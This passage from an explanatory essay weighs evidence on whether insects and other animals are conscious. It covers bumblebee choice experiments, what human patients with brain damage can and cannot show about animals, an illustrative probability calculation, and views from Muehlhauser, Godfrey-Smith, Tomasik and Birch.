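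Evidence from insects has grown quickly. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heat when both feeders held equally sweet sugar water, but accepted it more often when the heated feeder was sweeter. They chose by colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so their choice was not just a reflex in the leg. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, an introduction to a set of papers published in 2025, mentions that fruit flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol, although it shortens their lives. In one of those papers, *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues review work on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep in insects. They think the evidence is mounting but that there can still be "no formal certainty".

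In 2025 Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues estimated that a trout suffocating in air suffers about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. They assumed that trout feel pain to make this estimate, so it isn't evidence that trout do.

People stay conscious on antidepressants and psychedelics, so an animal's brain chemistry probably does not have to match a healthy human's for the animal to have experiences. But anaesthetics make people unconscious, which shows that this tolerance has limits, and no one knows what the equivalent limits would be in a crayfish.

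### A damaged human brain is not a model of an insect

All the human evidence is limited because a patient's brain grew under the direction of human genes, and in most cases the missing part was present while the rest developed. An insect's ancestors, by contrast, never had a human cortex. Brian Key wrote in 2016 that comparing neural mechanisms works better between related species whose nervous systems develop in similar ways.

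A cortex might help the brainstem to develop the capacity for experience and then become unnecessary, much as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until the last stone is in place. Brain regions may depend on each other in this way, since EG's left frontal lobe apparently could not develop language areas without a temporal lobe beside it. If the cortex is needed only during development, then experience that survives its later loss would not be evidence about whether a fish or a fly, which never had a cortex, has experience.

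This objection applies less to people who never had the missing part. The woman in Shandong shows that a human brain can develop consciousness without a cerebellum. But she still had the rest of a human brain, including a cortex with billions of neurons. In hydranencephaly, the hemispheres have usually begun to form before something destroys them, so even children with this condition may have had some cortex for part of their development.

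The objection also counts against using patients to show that animals *lack* experience. Klein and Barron note that an animal with a damaged cortex differs from one that never had a cortex. The biologist Jon Mallatt and the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg suggest that in mammals, the cortex took over some of the work of consciousness after it evolved. If so, a person might go blind without a visual cortex while a fish sees well with its midbrain, and blindsight would be a poor guide to what a fish experiences.

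So evidence from patients can weaken the claim that experience requires some human feature, but it can't show what would be sufficient for experience in another animal. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that experience requires a cortex, and gives insects a 30 per cent chance of experience if it does not. The overall chance for insects is then $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6 per cent. Now suppose they decide that the behaviour of children with hydranencephaly is twice as likely if a cortex is unnecessary as if it is necessary. Their confidence that it is necessary falls from 80 to 67 per cent, and the chance for insects rises to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how evidence from patients can matter without making insect consciousness likely. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 30 per cent estimate, which depends on evidence about insects.

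### How widespread experience might be

Muehlhauser concluded in 2017 that mammals, birds and fish were more likely than not to be conscious and that insects probably were not. He called his probabilities "made-up" and found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying.

Scientists have since become more willing to consider that insects might be conscious. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of researchers launched in April 2024 and hundreds have signed, states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. A realistic possibility can be well below 50 per cent, so someone could sign the declaration and still agree with Muehlhauser that insects are probably not conscious. Klein and Barron point out that the declaration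 relies heavily on behavioural signs and does not explain how such different brains could all produce experience.

Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Key and colleagues start by assuming that insects have no experience and ask for evidence against this. Scientists often defend that starting point with a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised against explaining behaviour by a "higher" mental process when a "lower" one would do. Klein and Barron answer that the rule applies only if experience is a higher process, and they think experience is old and widespread. Morten Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, doubts that any available experiment could settle the question, because researchers cannot measure experience in an insect and their theories differ on whether experience needs particular neural structures.

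Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms, and thinks that brains with very different layouts can support it. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved objects past fruit flies and recorded an electrical rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in their brains. Rewards changed the rhythm, and it was much weaker when the flies were in a sleep-like state. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the lack of a cortex is a poor reason to rule out experience in flies, and there is more reason for moral caution about insects than about present-day computers. However, the rhythm seems to track attention, which may not require experience, since people with blindsight can direct their attention to a spot where they say they see nothing.

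In 2016, Open Philanthropy staff interviewed Tomasik about his much broader view, which they called his "brand of panpsychism" (panpsychism is the view that mind is present throughout nature). He thinks people have to choose which processes to care about as suffering, because there is no hidden fact about which systems suffer in the way there is a fact about which have mass. He favours caring about a wide range of systems, including insects and some computer programs. Someone who agrees with him would treat evidence about brain damage as a guide to how closely an animal's processes resemble the ones people already care about.

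Birch draws a related but more troubling conclusion from the common view that experience is identical to some physical property of the brain. When people use the word "consciousness" for their own experience, several such properties are present at once. One might be a detailed pattern of neural activity found only in mammals, and another a more general function that mammals share with birds, fish, octopuses and insects. If nothing about how people use the word determines which property it refers to, there may be no fact about whether an octopus is conscious. There may then also be no fact about how much priority the octopus's interests deserve, since a conscious animal's interests normally deserve higher priority than those of an animal that behaves the same way but feels nothing.
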